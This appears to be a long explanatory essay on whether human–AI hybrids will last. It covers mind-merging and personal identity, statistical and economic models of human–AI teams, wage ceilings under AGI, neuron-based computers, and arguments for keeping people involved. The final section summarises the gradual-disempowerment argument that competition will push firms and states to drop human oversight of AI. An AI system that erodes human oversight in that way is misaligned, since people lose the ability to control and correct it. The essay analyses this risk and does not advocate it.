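### Schneider's warning

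Schneider thinks that people who merge with AI may die in the process. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) imagine a clinic in 2045 that sells a package called "Merge", which gradually enhances all of a customer's mental functions and moves them to the cloud over five years. If this removes something essential to who the customer is, buying the package is "tantamount to suicide", however intelligent the resulting mind may be.

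Turner and Schneider describe four theories of what a person is. The last column of the table shows what each theory would mean for the end of the hybrid.

| What a person is | After full replacement | The end of the hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| A particular body and brain | The person has died | A loss, even if the new mind is happy |
| A soul | The person survives only if the soul stays | Impossible to judge without knowing where the soul is |
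| Memories, beliefs and character connected over time | The person survives if the connections hold | Growth, unless enhancement breaks the connections |
| Nothing lasting, because the self is an illusion | There was nobody to survive or die | Good or bad depending on the happiness and suffering that follow |

People who want to merge often think of the mind as a program that can run on any hardware. Turner and Schneider object that a program is abstract, like an equation, whereas minds exist in time and cause things to happen. A defender could answer that a person is like a program running on a particular machine, which does both. But two machines can run the same program at once, so the problem of BioDave and DigiDave returns.

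Schneider hopes doctors can test whether chips support consciousness by asking patients whether they lose any experience when a chip replaces brain tissue. Such a test could expose a bad chip. But if Chalmers is right that a perfect substitute would leave behaviour unchanged, patients with a perfect chip would give the same answers whether or not their experience had changed.

Testing survival is even harder, because somebody who had replaced the customer would have all the customer's memories and sincerely claim to be the customer. Chalmers expects that most people will accept gradual replacement once friends and relatives have gone through it and seem the same. But they would seem the same even if Schneider's fears were justified, so this acceptance wouldn't be evidence that they had survived.

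Turner and Schneider therefore recommend "metaphysical humility". They want regulators to make sellers explain the disagreement about survival, much as drug companies disclose medical risks. They also suggest counselling like that offered before genetic tests. For now, they favour biological enhancements over replacing brain tissue with chips.

### Is continuity enough?

People who believe that memory and character are enough for survival can reply that the customer keeps everything that matters. The customer still remembers their childhood, loves the same people and wants to finish the same projects. Chalmers has compared uploading after death to waking up in the morning. "Each waking is really like a new dawn," he says in Zimmer's *Brain Cuttings* (2011), and he thinks this kind of survival is good enough.

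On this view, refusing an artificial part can be riskier than accepting one. Turner and Schneider acknowledge that a memory-storage device could help a person with Alzheimer's disease preserve their psychological continuity. Chips might do the same if they can carry memories and personality. But a sudden large change in memory or personality could break that continuity, so the theory supports replacement more than dramatic enhancement.

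Chalmers thought that people could survive even a complete redesign of their minds if it happened gradually and each stage was reasonably continuous with the one before. Moravec described a longer series of such changes, in which his patients first make themselves less easily bored, so they can tolerate thinking a thousand times faster, and then enlarge their memories. Later they trade skills and memories with one another, until "you will remember mostly other people's experiences". He expected ideas such as death and identity to lose their present meaning.

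Each of these changes might be small, but the final mind could have almost nothing in common with the patient's original one. People also change a great deal between the ages of 5 and 80, and few of us would call that death. But an 80-year-old's memories are mostly of their own life, so it is doubtful whether what Moravec describes is growth in the same sense.

### What kind of mind Dave₁₀₀ has

Dave₁₀₀ has a fully artificial mind, since none of its working parts are biological. Dave was a hybrid for 99 months, a little over eight years, and Shostak would be right that this stage was brief. But if Dave₁₀₀ is Dave, machines haven't displaced him, because he has become one, and the hybrid stage was a transitional period in his life, like adolescence. If Dave₁₀₀ is somebody else, Dave gradually died over those eight years.

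Schneider wrote in Nautilus that she prefers "postbiological" to "artificial", partly because engineers could build a computer entirely from biological materials. To judge what would be lost, it may help more to ask where a mind came from than what it is made of. Chalmers distinguishes human-based AI, which starts from a person, from AI that people design in some other way. He expects human-based minds to keep most basic human values, including the bad ones, though those would at least be familiar. Human values could therefore outlast the hybrid even if Dave himself did not survive.

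Chalmers also takes seriously the possibility that there is no deep fact about survival. Once we know which memories, experiences and body parts continue, there may be nothing left to discover about whether Dave "really" survived. Whether the change was loss or growth would then depend on how much we value each kind of continuity. Chalmers thinks gradual replacement would, on this view, be nearly as good as ordinary survival.

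### Competing with minds designed from scratch

Even if Dave survives, he may not keep up with fully artificial minds. Moravec called genetically engineered people second-rate robots because their designers could only use protein built according to DNA. His own patients have a similar handicap, because every improvement has to leave them recognisably themselves. Schneider wrote similarly of aliens that a superintelligence that kept the mental features of its biological makers would put a "design ceiling" on itself.

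A copied brain might also cost more to run. Moravec estimated that a computer would need to run 10 trillion instructions a second to do a brain's work. He scaled this figure up from computer-vision programs, which do roughly the same job as the retina without copying its cells. Simulating every neuron would presumably take more computing, so a designed mind could match Dave₁₀₀'s abilities on cheaper hardware.

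Dave could try to escape these limits by gradually redesigning himself. But he would have to remain Dave at every stage, so he would face much the same restriction as natural selection, which can't take a cell apart and start again. His rivals' designers could throw away a bad design. The faster those rivals improved, the stronger Dave's incentive would be to make bigger changes or replace his own abilities with better ones from elsewhere. Moravec expected this incentive to be "overwhelming". Competition could therefore push people into the changes that make their survival most doubtful.

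Chalmers conceded in 2010 that designed AI might well surpass people before human-based AI did. That looks more likely now, because AI agents can do the engineering for a research paper but nobody can copy a living human brain. People who replaced their brains to become the machines' peers might then still be inferior to them. Chalmers suggested that superhuman machines might help people enhance themselves if they were designed with that goal. Dave would then depend on the machines' goals as much as his neighbours who had kept their brains.

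## When a weaker partner still adds value

Chalmers worried that people who kept their brains would be inferior to the machines around them. An inferior partner can still be useful, under conditions that statistics and economics define fairly exactly. To make a team more accurate, the person has to contribute information the machine lacks, and the team has to give it the right weight. To be worth paying for, the person also has to cost less than the extra computing that would bring the same improvement.

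### Averaging two estimates

Suppose an AI and a person both estimate the price of a house. Neither guesses too high or too low on average, but both make errors. The AI's errors have a standard deviation of 1, in tens of thousands of dollars, and the person's have a standard deviation of 2, so the person is typically wrong by twice as much. The team averages the two estimates, giving the person a weight of w and the AI the rest. If a and h are the standard deviations of the AI and the person, and r is the correlation between their errors, the best weight for the person is

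w = (a² − r·a·h) / (a² + h² − 2r·a·h).

With independent errors (r = 0), this gives 1/(1 + 4), or 1/5. The variance of the team's error (its average squared error) is then 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8. The AI alone has a variance of 1, so adding a partner who is half as accurate still reduces the variance by a fifth.

Suppose the AI averages four equally informative clues about the house and the person has just one, which gives the same standard deviations of 1 and 2. If the AI doesn't have the person's clue, the team has five clues, and the person's should get a fifth of the weight. But if the person's clue is one of the AI's four, the correlation between the AI's and the person's errors is 0.5, and the formula gives the person a weight of zero because the AI's average already includes that clue.

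When the correlation is above 0.5, the best weight on the person's estimate is negative, so the team should move its estimate away from the person's. At 0.8, for example, the person's weight is −1/3 and the variance is again 0.8. The person is then useful because their errors exaggerate the AI's, and few employers would pay for that.

If the AI improves until its standard deviation is 0.2, it has in effect 100 clues, and the person adds one more, provided that clue is still independent. The best weight for the person's estimate then falls to about 1%, and including it reduces the variance by only about 1%, even though the person knows as much as before. The correlation at which the person adds nothing also falls, from 0.5 to 0.1.

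Giving the person too much weight can do much more damage than leaving them out. A simple average of the original two estimates has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than the AI alone, as is any average that gives the person more than 40% of the weight. After the AI improves, that limit falls to about 2%. A team that kept giving the person 20% out of habit would have a variance of about 0.19, more than four times the AI's own 0.04. Dropping the person would raise the variance only 1% above that of the best weighting. This may partly explain why teams in experiments with a stronger AI so often did worse than the AI alone.

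A second AI could also take the person's place. Averaging the estimates of two AIs whose errors each have a standard deviation of 1 gives an error variance of (1 + r)/2, where r is now the correlation between the two AIs' errors. This is lower than the 0.8 achieved with the person if r is below 0.6. The weaker human is therefore a better partner than a second strong AI only if r is above 0.6, meaning that the two AIs tend to make the same mistakes.

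These figures are for a team that uses the same weight in every case. A team can gain more if it knows in advance where the person is stronger, as the fact-checking team did.

### Helping before replacing

A team may not know the best weights, and people tend to combine advice badly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models both problems with a setup much like the example with clues. The person and the AI each have some of the clues about an unknown quantity. The AI reports its estimate, and the person makes the final decision.

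The model measures the quality of information by its precision, which is one divided by the variance and rises in proportion to the number of clues. The person's clues have precision H, the AI's clues have precision A, and what everybody knew beforehand has precision P. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

If the person used the advice perfectly, having the AI could never hurt. The team would also always beat the AI alone, as long as the person had at least one clue that the AI lacked. But Amin and colleagues assume that the person makes a common mistake called correlation neglect, treating the AI's estimate as entirely new evidence and so counting the shared clues twice. A doctor makes this mistake if she sees a worrying test result, learns that the AI's estimate is also worrying, and becomes twice as confident, even though the AI used the same test.

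With this mistake, the average squared errors are

- 1/(P + H) for the person alone,
- 1/(P + A) for the AI alone,
- 1/T + 2λA/T² for the person with the AI, where T = P + H + A.

The last term is the penalty for overlap. It is zero when the two share no clues and grows as they share more.

As the AI improves, its advice first starts to make the person more accurate, and later the AI alone becomes more accurate than the person with its advice. Complementarity exists only between these two thresholds. The table uses the formulas of Amin and colleagues with P equal to H, as in their illustrations, and gives the AI's precision as a multiple of the person's.

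| Overlap | AI starts to help at | AI should replace the person at |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Any precision | 2.6 |
| 50% | Any precision | 1.4 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 75% or more | No complementarity | 1.0 |

As the person's and the AI's clues overlap more, the range of AI ability where the pair beats either one alone shrinks from both ends. At 60% overlap, a weak AI makes the person worse, because double-counting the shared clues does more harm than the few new clues do good. At 75%, the range disappears, and the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone. The range disappears at a higher overlap if the person knows a lot more than everybody knew beforehand.

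Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is "ultimately unavoidable" if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. The second condition matters because a person who used AI perfectly would never make the hybrid perform worse than the AI alone. Hybrids might therefore stay useful for longer if people were trained to use AI better, or if the interface separated new information from what the person already has. They also suggest training AI to predict what people miss, which would reduce the overlap between the AI's information and the person's.

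The benefit of using the advice perfectly may be small, though. With an overlap of 25% and an AI three times as precise as the person, the average squared error is 0.25 for the AI alone, 0.26 for a person who double-counts and about 0.245 for a person who uses the advice perfectly. Even ideal training would reduce the error by only about 2% compared with the AI alone, and the model doesn't include the person's salary.

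Even weak evidence can sometimes be very valuable. In an example from the paper, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has given an opinion and it is positive, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83%, which can justify it. A second AI with independent evidence would do just as well as the doctor, so the example is a stronger argument for having two sources of evidence than for including a person.

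Amin and colleagues expect the overlap to stay roughly constant as AI improves. If a doctor already knows 30% of what is in the records available to AI, the doctor will also know about 30% of whatever a better model extracts from them. But this assumes that the AI keeps using the same kinds of records. A camera in the consulting room could give it clues that only the doctor used to have. If the AI eventually had all the doctor's clues, the doctor would have nothing to add, even when using its advice perfectly. The doctor can therefore keep improving on the AI's accuracy only by having information that the AI lacks.

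The model covers only one kind of misuse. The kidney specialists in the previous experiments mostly made the opposite mistake, giving good advice too little weight. Amin and colleagues prove more generally that, for many common ways of scoring errors, the benefit of AI advice is the value of its new information minus a penalty for any kind of misuse. They leave estimating overlap in real jobs for future work, and nobody has yet used the model to do it, so we can't say how many professions are above or below 75%.

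### Comparative advantage

A person who adds nothing to the machine's accuracy may still save some of its time. Suppose a hospital has a machine that can read 100 scans or write 20 letters to patients in an hour, while a person can read one scan or write two letters. The machine is faster at both jobs, but it could read five scans in the time it takes to write one letter. The person could read only half a scan in the time they take to write one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in writing letters, meaning that they give up less scan reading for each letter they write.

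If the hospital needs 20 letters and has ten hours of each worker's time, it can divide the work in two ways:

| | Letters | Scans |
|---|---|---|
| Person reads scans, machine does both jobs | 20 | 910 |
| Person writes letters, machine reads scans | 20 | 1,000 |

The second arrangement produces 90 more scans with the same workers. It would still produce more however much faster the machine became at both jobs, as long as the machine remained relatively better at scans and its time was limited. Econlib similarly argues that radiologists should do the work that depends on context, because the computing power needed for that work could diagnose thousands of other scans.

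Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the work pays enough to live on. The person's ten hours of letters saved the hospital one hour of machine time. If another machine-hour rents for a dollar, nobody who can rent one has a reason to pay the person more than ten cents an hour for the letters. The draught horses on American farms must also have had a comparative advantage in something, but their numbers collapsed once their work was worth less than it cost to keep them.

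Even ten cents may be too much to pay the person, because somebody has to explain what to write and check the letters. If the machine could write the letters itself in six minutes and spends two minutes explaining and checking, the person saves it only four minutes. If explaining and checking take six minutes, the person saves it nothing. The argument from comparative advantage assumes that trading takes no time, effort or money, but a fast machine may do a small job in less time than it needs to explain it.

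### The ceiling on wages

In *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, Zhu (2026) derives the same limit for any work in which AI can substitute for people. If a machine needs m hours to do what a person does in one, and a machine-hour costs p, the person's hourly wage can't exceed m × p. In the hospital, that is 0.1 × $1, or 10 cents. In the proof, a cost-cutting employer would use only machines if people charged more than this limit, only people if they charged less, and both only if the wage were exactly at the limit. A shortage of workers can't push the wage above the limit, because the employer would rent more computing instead.

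Zhu gives figures as illustrations rather than estimates, using 2024–25 prices, when renting a high-end chip cost about $2 an hour. If an advanced model needs one chip-hour to do an hour of a skilled office worker's job, the ceiling is $2 an hour. Varying the chip price and the person's productivity relative to the AI gives a range of $1 to $10. For simpler tasks that a small model can do, such as sorting documents, the range is 5 to 20 cents. These figures leave out the cost of finding and correcting the AI's mistakes, and they apply only to the parts of a job that AI can do as well as a person.

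A person whose knowledge improves the machine's answer can earn more than this, but no more than it would cost to get the same improvement from a second AI or a new sensor. This limit disappears only if no amount of computing or equipment could replace what the person contributes.

### When computing power is scarce

The most the hospital could sensibly pay a person is low because an hour of machine time is cheap. If a drug company would pay $200 for that hour, using six minutes of it on letters would give up research worth $20. The hospital could then sensibly pay a person up to $20 an hour to write the letters, even though the machine would still be ten times as fast. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) used comparative advantage to argue that people could keep good jobs however capable AI became. Many readers took this as a prediction, but when Smith reposted the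 piece two years later, he stressed that he had only called it possible.

High prices for computing encourage companies to build more capacity, so the price will stay high only if something limits the supply. Zhu mentions chip factories, electricity, water, land and government policy as possible limits. A tax on computing would also raise the ceiling, which is proportional to the price.

For scarce computing to protect wages, its price must also rise at least as fast as machines become more efficient at the work people do. If better software let the machine write the person's two letters in six seconds instead of six minutes, the ceiling on the person's wage would fall to a sixtieth of its old level. To keep it at $20, the price of a machine-hour would have to rise from $200 to $12,000.

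### Restrepo's economy after human-level AI

The economist Restrepo (2025) applies this reasoning to a whole economy in *We Won't be Missed*. (He discloses that he sits on an advisory council at Anthropic.) He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning that computers can do any economically valuable work with some finite amount of computing power. He also assumes that total computing power grows without limit while the population stays the same.

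Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, which he suggests may include the arts, hospitality and the work of judges, can stay at the same level without limiting growth. In his model, computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

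Restrepo explains why people can't keep any of the bottleneck work to themselves for long, even if they have a comparative advantage in it. If only people did one kind of bottleneck work, its output would stay fixed while computers produced more and more of everything else. The economy would then gain more by moving some computers into the scarce work. Even in the standard theory of trade, a very large country may produce both goods and set the price at which a small one trades. Computers are like the large country, and in the hospital example they would end up writing letters as well as reading scans.

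Once computers can do all the bottleneck work, total output settles at

output = A × (computing power + the computing power people's work saves),

plus the value of any work left entirely to people. Here A is what one more unit of computing power adds to output. If it would take ten units to replace an hour of a plumber's work, and each could produce $4 of output elsewhere, the plumber earns $40. People doing work that computers don't do earn less than it would cost to automate them. Restrepo's explanation is that there are so many of them, and their wages are so low, that automation isn't worthwhile.

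The plumber still earns $40 when the economy is a thousand times larger. Because computing power grows without limit and people's work doesn't, the share of income that goes to labour falls towards zero. If people's work is equivalent to 100 units of computing power and computers supply another 100, labour gets half the income. When computers supply 9,900, labour gets 1%. Restrepo writes that in this future "we would not be missed" if half of humanity stopped working, whereas today the economy would collapse.

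Judging by his figures, this future seems some way off. He cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and that a single brain performs at least 10¹⁵. Eight billion brains would then perform at least 8 × 10²⁴, or 8,000 times as many as the computers. The comparison is crude because a computer might need far more or far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job.

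High wages during the transition can easily make a job look safer than it is. If AI learns tasks one at a time and computing power is plentiful, the people who can still do an unautomated bottleneck task may earn a large premium because they are scarce. The premium would be greatest for those whose skill was badly needed. When AI learns the last task they can do, their wage drops suddenly to the cost of the computing that could replace them. If computing power is the main constraint instead, wages adjust gradually.

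### What Restrepo's premises leave out

Each premise leads to a different part of the result. Wages have a ceiling because every task takes a finite amount of computing power. They stay above zero because computing power is limited at any given moment, so using it for one job means not using it for another. Labour's share falls toward zero because computing power grows forever.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, question both premises. Some work may have no computing equivalent, such as professional sport, where people pay to watch other people struggle. The economy could still grow without human labour, but the wages of people who do such work would no longer have a ceiling. They also doubt that computing power will keep growing as it has. By one measure, microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year from 1994 to 2003 but by only 4% a year from 2015 to 2018. Specialised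 AI chips have kept improving for longer, but Thompson and colleagues expect them to reach the same physical limits.

If computing became too expensive to expand, the economy could settle into using a limited amount of it, with people still doing much of the work. Thompson and colleagues cite a study estimating that people would remain cheaper for decades at many tasks computer vision could already do, even if the cost of automating halved every year. Cost could therefore keep a hybrid in use long after a machine could do the job alone. Cost similarly limited early steamships on long routes.

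Restrepo also finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. He argues that a group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Thompson and colleagues point out that his comparison starts from an economy with no automation at all, so it doesn't show that workers would be better off than they are today. The zone would also have to compete with the AI economy for land and minerals.

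Other models predict much lower wages after full automation. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes one in which machines add to the supply of labour. Output is A × F(K, L + M), where K is ordinary capital such as buildings, L is human labour and M is machines. Suppose F is the square root of K × (L + M). If L + M quadruples and K stays the same, each worker, human or machine, adds half as much to output, so the wage halves. If K also quadruples, the wage stays the same. Wages hold up in Restrepo's model because only computing power and people are scarce, and a shortage of land or equipment could undo that result.

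In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) show that long-run wages depend heavily on whether there is a limit to the complexity of tasks people can do. They assume that machines can do increasingly complex tasks over time. If there is no limit for people, and enough of the work is very complex, people always have something left to do and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation moves faster than the economy accumulates capital. A limit seems the more natural assumption for any fixed list of tasks, since a human brain is finite, but the unlimited case may describe the economy better if people keep inventing harder tasks.

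### A stable mixture of human and machine work

New tasks are what keep people employed in a model by Alpay, Kilictas and colleagues (2025), in *Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation*. They conclude that work will settle into a lasting division between people and machines. If x is the share of tasks that machines do, it changes each year by

α(1 − x) − βx,

where α is the rate at which machines take over human tasks and β is the rate at which new human tasks appear, relative to the work machines already do. The two flows balance when x = α/(α + β). With α at 10% and β at 5%, machines end up with two-thirds of the tasks and people keep one-third. Starting from 10% in 2025, the machines' share reaches 64.5% by 2045.

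People keep a third of the tasks because Alpay and colleagues assume that β, the rate at which new human tasks appear, stays constant and above zero. If new human tasks stopped appearing, machines would eventually do everything. If β fell from 5% to 1%, people would keep only about 9% of the tasks. Alpay and colleagues say their rates are illustrative and don't come from data, although they argue that technology has repeatedly created new kinds of work.

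The proportions are stable, but people don't keep the same tasks. Each year a tenth of the human tasks pass to machines, so a task stays with people for ten years on average. In Kulveit and Hadshar's terms, each kind of work could still enter an AI period while the economy as a whole always had some human work. People would have to keep retraining, and the new tasks might not suit those who had lost the old ones.

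Alpay and colleagues also prove more generally that the division of work must settle if tasks only ever move from people to machines. But the proof doesn't show that any tasks will be left for people, since the division would also be stable if machines did everything.

Another version of their model adds no new tasks. It ranks tasks by complexity from 0 to 1, and machines take over all tasks below a boundary that rises every year. Machines do 60% of the tasks by 2045, when the simulation ends. If the boundary kept rising at the same rate, it would pass the most complex task in about 2109. The lasting human share in the first version therefore depends entirely on new tasks that machines can't do at first. If a machine could learn any new job as quickly as a person, β would be zero.

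## Arguments that the human part will last

Some writers expect the human part to last even if machines learn every new job as quickly as people and nobody needs a person for their skill as a result. They argue that the brain has physical advantages, that people may improve along with their machines, or that some decisions belong to people however capable the machines become.

### Neurons on a chip

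A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single high-end AI chip can draw 700 watts or more. If energy comes to limit how much thinking the world can do, the most energy-efficient minds might be partly biological. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary chips are approaching their physical limits, while networks of living neurons keep learning and adapting on a fraction of the power.

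The Australian company Cortical Labs makes the CL1, a computer containing human neurons grown from adult donors' skin or blood cells. The neurons spread across a chip, where electrodes stimulate them and record their responses. Each unit holds about 200,000 neurons and can keep them alive for up to six months, according to TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers*.

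Zhou and colleagues tested 26 of these cultures on a task in which a simulated agent looked for food on a six-by-six grid. Electrical pulses signalled whether the smell of food was strongest ahead, to the left, or in either of the other two directions (right or behind). The neurons' activity determined whether the agent moved forward or turned. The researchers tried about 1,300 ways of delivering the pulses, over more than 4,000 hours, and found 12 that consistently produced learning. With these settings, the neurons scored higher than a standard learning program that had taken the same number of steps.

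Comparing neurons and programs by number of steps favours the neurons, because a program can easily practise for millions of steps, and no test in this experiment ran for more than 150. The task was also so easy that a programmer could probably solve it with three rules: go forward if the smell is ahead, turn left if it is to the left, and turn right if it is to the right. So the experiment is some evidence that neurons learn from few examples, but not that they navigate better than a computer.

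Cortical Labs has since used neurons to steer a robot dog towards a target. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells*, describes the technology as "not particularly fast or efficient yet". McRae (2026), in *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*, reports that millimetre-wide pieces of lab-grown human forebrain tissue, when combined, recognised Braille characters with up to 83% accuracy.

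Nobody has shown that such machines save energy. A rack of 20 CL1 units has been running at the National University of Singapore since August, but Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) notes that the energy claim has no published benchmark. A rack of 30 units draws 850 to 1,000 watts, or about 30 watts a unit, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*. Each unit has 200,000 neurons, yet it draws more power than a whole brain, which has about 86 billion. The CL1 therefore uses over half a million times as much power per neuron as a brain does. Most of that power presumably runs the life support and electronics, and a larger device could spread this power use over more neurons.

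A brain in a living person also needs life support. The whole body uses about 115 watts and gets it from food, which is a much more expensive source of energy than electricity. A day's food contains about 2.8 kilowatt-hours, and that much electricity from the grid would usually cost less than a dollar.

Even if living chips became cheaper than silicon, they would only weakly support the claim that the human part will last. In a hybrid, a human brain contributes to the thinking. The cells on a CL1 have human DNA but no memories or wishes, and their donor has no further involvement. Mouse neurons might work just as well. The machine would be partly alive, so it would not be a fully artificial mind, but it would not be a hybrid with a person either, because the neurons would be just a component. If somebody grew enough tissue to support experiences, the result might be a new kind of biological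 mind, but it would not keep existing people involved.

### Pearce and unified experience

The philosopher David Pearce thinks that the most capable minds will stay biological at the core, because digital computers can't have the unified experience that people have. His argument, which he set out in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012) and later essays, has four premises:

1. Experience is a basic feature of the physical world, so even a single neuron may have a trace of it.
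2. A mind is more than a collection of such traces. Somebody watching a red ball roll past has one experience of a round, red, moving thing, although different groups of neurons respond to its shape, colour and movement. Philosophers call this combination "binding".
3. Separate neurons that merely exchange signals can't produce this unity. Pearce thinks it requires a quantum superposition, a single physical state that spans many neurons at once. Digital computers work only because their parts don't combine in this way, so no program could give one a unified mind.
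4. Binding is useful. Some people with brain damage can see only one object at a time, or can't see movement, and this disables them badly. A mind without experience also can't investigate pain or colour from the inside.

Pearce concludes that a complete superintelligence must be conscious. He expects it to come from people who edit their own genes and use digital AI as a tool, including through implants. Such a superintelligence would be a hybrid with a permanent biological part.

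Physicists have mostly attacked the third premise. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that a superposition of neurons firing and not firing would break down within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, at least ten billion times faster than a thought. Pearce accepts that such states are very brief but believes that experience consists of them. He has proposed looking for the interference they should cause in cultured neurons, which nobody has found so far. Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons one by one also counts against Pearce, because it implies a digital copy of a brain would have the same experiences.

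The fourth premise looks weaker than it did in 2012. Digital programs now pick out moving objects in crowded scenes well enough to drive cars. Either these programs have binding, in which case Pearce is wrong about computers, or the task doesn't require it. He can still argue that a machine that has never felt pain lacks some knowledge of pain. But a company doesn't need that knowledge to develop a better battery, so unconscious machines could replace hybrids in nearly all paid work even if the first three premises were true.

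His argument also rules out only digital computers. An engineer convinced by it might try to build a quantum device with unified experience, and that would be a fully artificial mind.

The argument does give people a reason to choose hybrids. If digital minds feel nothing, a world of only digital minds might achieve a great deal with nobody to enjoy it. Bostrom compared such a world to a Disneyland without children. Anyone who took this possibility seriously would want conscious beings to stay in charge, even when they made the work slower or worse.

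### Could people improve as fast as machines?

In Nautilus' *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, the physicist Stephen Hsu argued that brains, like machines, can improve, contrary to what the case against hybrids usually assumes. He expects parents and doctors to select and edit embryos for intelligence, and he thinks the possible gain is about 100 standard deviations, which would mean an IQ of over 1,000.

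A simple model shows where such a large number can come from. Suppose that each of 10,000 places in the genome adds or subtracts one unit of ability at random. The average total is zero and the standard deviation is √10,000, or 100 units. A person with the better version at every place would score 10,000, which is 100 standard deviations above average. Nobody comes close to that score by chance, since reaching it is as unlikely as tossing 10,000 heads in a row.

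Hsu describes a feedback loop in which smarter people invent better learning algorithms, and the algorithms find more of the genes that affect intelligence. He also thinks progress in AI will slow without smarter people, because the inner workings of advanced systems may be too complicated for today's researchers to understand.

The figure of 100 standard deviations assumes that the small effects keep adding up far outside the observed range. They may well stop adding up, since a brain still has to fit in a skull and live on the energy the body can supply. Speed is a bigger problem, because better algorithms can speed up the genetics but can't make children grow up faster. A child born from an edited embryo in 2028 would hardly be doing research before 2050. If AI companies released a major new model every six months, they would release 44 in that time. Careful doctors would also want to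 see how the first children turned out before making larger changes, so each round of improvement could take 20 years.

Hsu also expected ethical concerns to slow the development of machine intelligence, since restarting a computer is different from restarting "a sentient being with memories". The same concerns apply at least as strongly to embryos, and many countries already ban heritable gene editing. If Pearce is right that digital minds feel nothing, these concerns would not apply to machines.

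Since Hsu wrote, AI developers have greatly improved their systems without understanding them in much detail, and AI now does a growing share of the development work. The better designers he thought AI would need may turn out to be other machines. Hsu expected enhanced people to drive change for about a century and "perhaps eventually" be surpassed, while ordinary people quickly lost the ability to follow what was happening. So even if he is right, his argument is a reason to expect the human part to last a long time, but not for ever.

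### Deciding what the work is for

In *The Boundaries of Automation* (July 2026), Fourati, Schütze and colleagues argue for lasting human participation even if machines have every human ability. They accept that people and AI can complement each other, and that a person who can taste may help an AI that designs recipes. But they don't consider complementarity a "decisive basis" for the long run, because AI may acquire the same abilities or get better results by other means. They offer two other grounds.

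| Ground | Why people take part | Does it last as AI improves? |
|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | They can do something that the AI can't | Only if a useful difference remains |
| Normative or developmental | They are responsible for the result, or taking part is valuable in itself | Yes, if people still value taking part |
| Emergence | They find out what they want by working on it | Yes |

The normative part of the second ground concerns responsibility. A physician may get an excellent recommendation from an AI but still have to review and authorise the treatment, because she is accountable for it. People affected by an important decision may also want to inspect or contest it. The developmental part concerns what people gain from doing the work that they would not gain from a finished answer. A student works through a proof to learn, and a designer becomes a better judge of designs by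 trying several versions.

Fourati and colleagues emphasise emergence most. They argue that in some tasks the "target", their term for whatever determines success, isn't fixed until people have seen and reacted to possible results. In their example, a user asks for a picture of a modern coffee shop, looks at several, and realises that she wants a warm neighbourhood café. Working with the AI may reveal a wish the user already had but couldn't put into words, refine a vague wish into definite criteria, or create a new standard, as when a designer who began with minimalism decides, after seeing the options, that accessibility matters more.

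In symbols, ordinary automation has a fixed target G₀, and the machine looks for the result that best meets it. With emergence, the target at the next step is

Gₜ₊₁ = Φ(Hₜ),

where Hₜ is everything that has happened so far, including the drafts, the user's reactions and the earlier targets, and Φ is whatever process turns that history into a new target. An AI that knew only G₀ would not have enough information to work out where the user would end up.

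A sceptic can answer that a good enough AI would predict the user's whole change of mind and produce the café picture immediately. Fourati and colleagues reply that small errors build up. If an AI predicted each turn in the user's thinking with 90% accuracy, it would get 20 turns in a row right only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). They add that the user might reject a correctly predicted café because she hasn't yet made the comparisons that would lead her to like it. If the AI persuades her with a good explanation, the explanation replaces the longer exchange, but she has still taken part.

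But the sceptic's argument only requires an AI to find a café picture she likes as much as the one she would have reached, not to predict that exact picture. An AI might do this with very little help. According to Fourati and colleagues, a user who only accepts or rejects proposals can still shape the target. Her part could therefore last but shrink to accepting or rejecting a few proposals.

Fourati and colleagues also limit their argument to targets that come from a person, so it is almost true by definition that a person has to be involved. Much work has a target that is already settled, such as making a program run faster, and they agree that AI can do such work alone. If a company let an AI choose its goals too, the argument would give no reason why the AI must ask a person.

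### Authority without skill

A person who sets or approves the goals might not improve the work. Like the managers who approve code changes, this person is part of a hybrid only if they think about what they are approving. A physician who thinks about what she approves is part of a hybrid even if her vetoes make treatment slightly worse on average.

Setting goals is harder to classify. A diner who orders soup contributes nothing to the cook's thinking, but a client who goes through ten sketches with an architect, changing her mind about what a house is for, contributes to the design. The coffee-shop user is more like the client, so emergence is a reason to expect some real hybrids to last. But they would be hybrids in a narrow sense, because the machine would supply nearly all the ability and the person would supply the purpose.

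The person's contribution can also become less independent over time. Fourati and colleagues warn of "target collapse", in which an AI's suggestions lead many users towards the same few goals, and they note that users may later experience these goals as their own. A user who wants only what the AI has led her to want contributes very little, even if she approves every step. Fourati and colleagues therefore want systems that let users inspect how a goal has changed, go back to earlier versions and take a different direction.

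### Rivals who drop the human part

Keeping humans in charge when they add no skill usually has some drawback, if only the time spent waiting for a decision. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that anyone who accepts this drawback will be at a competitive disadvantage. Companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose business to companies that let AI decide, and states that rely on human officials and soldiers will fall behind states that don't. Firms will also stop training people for work they expect to automate soon, which makes it harder to keep people later.

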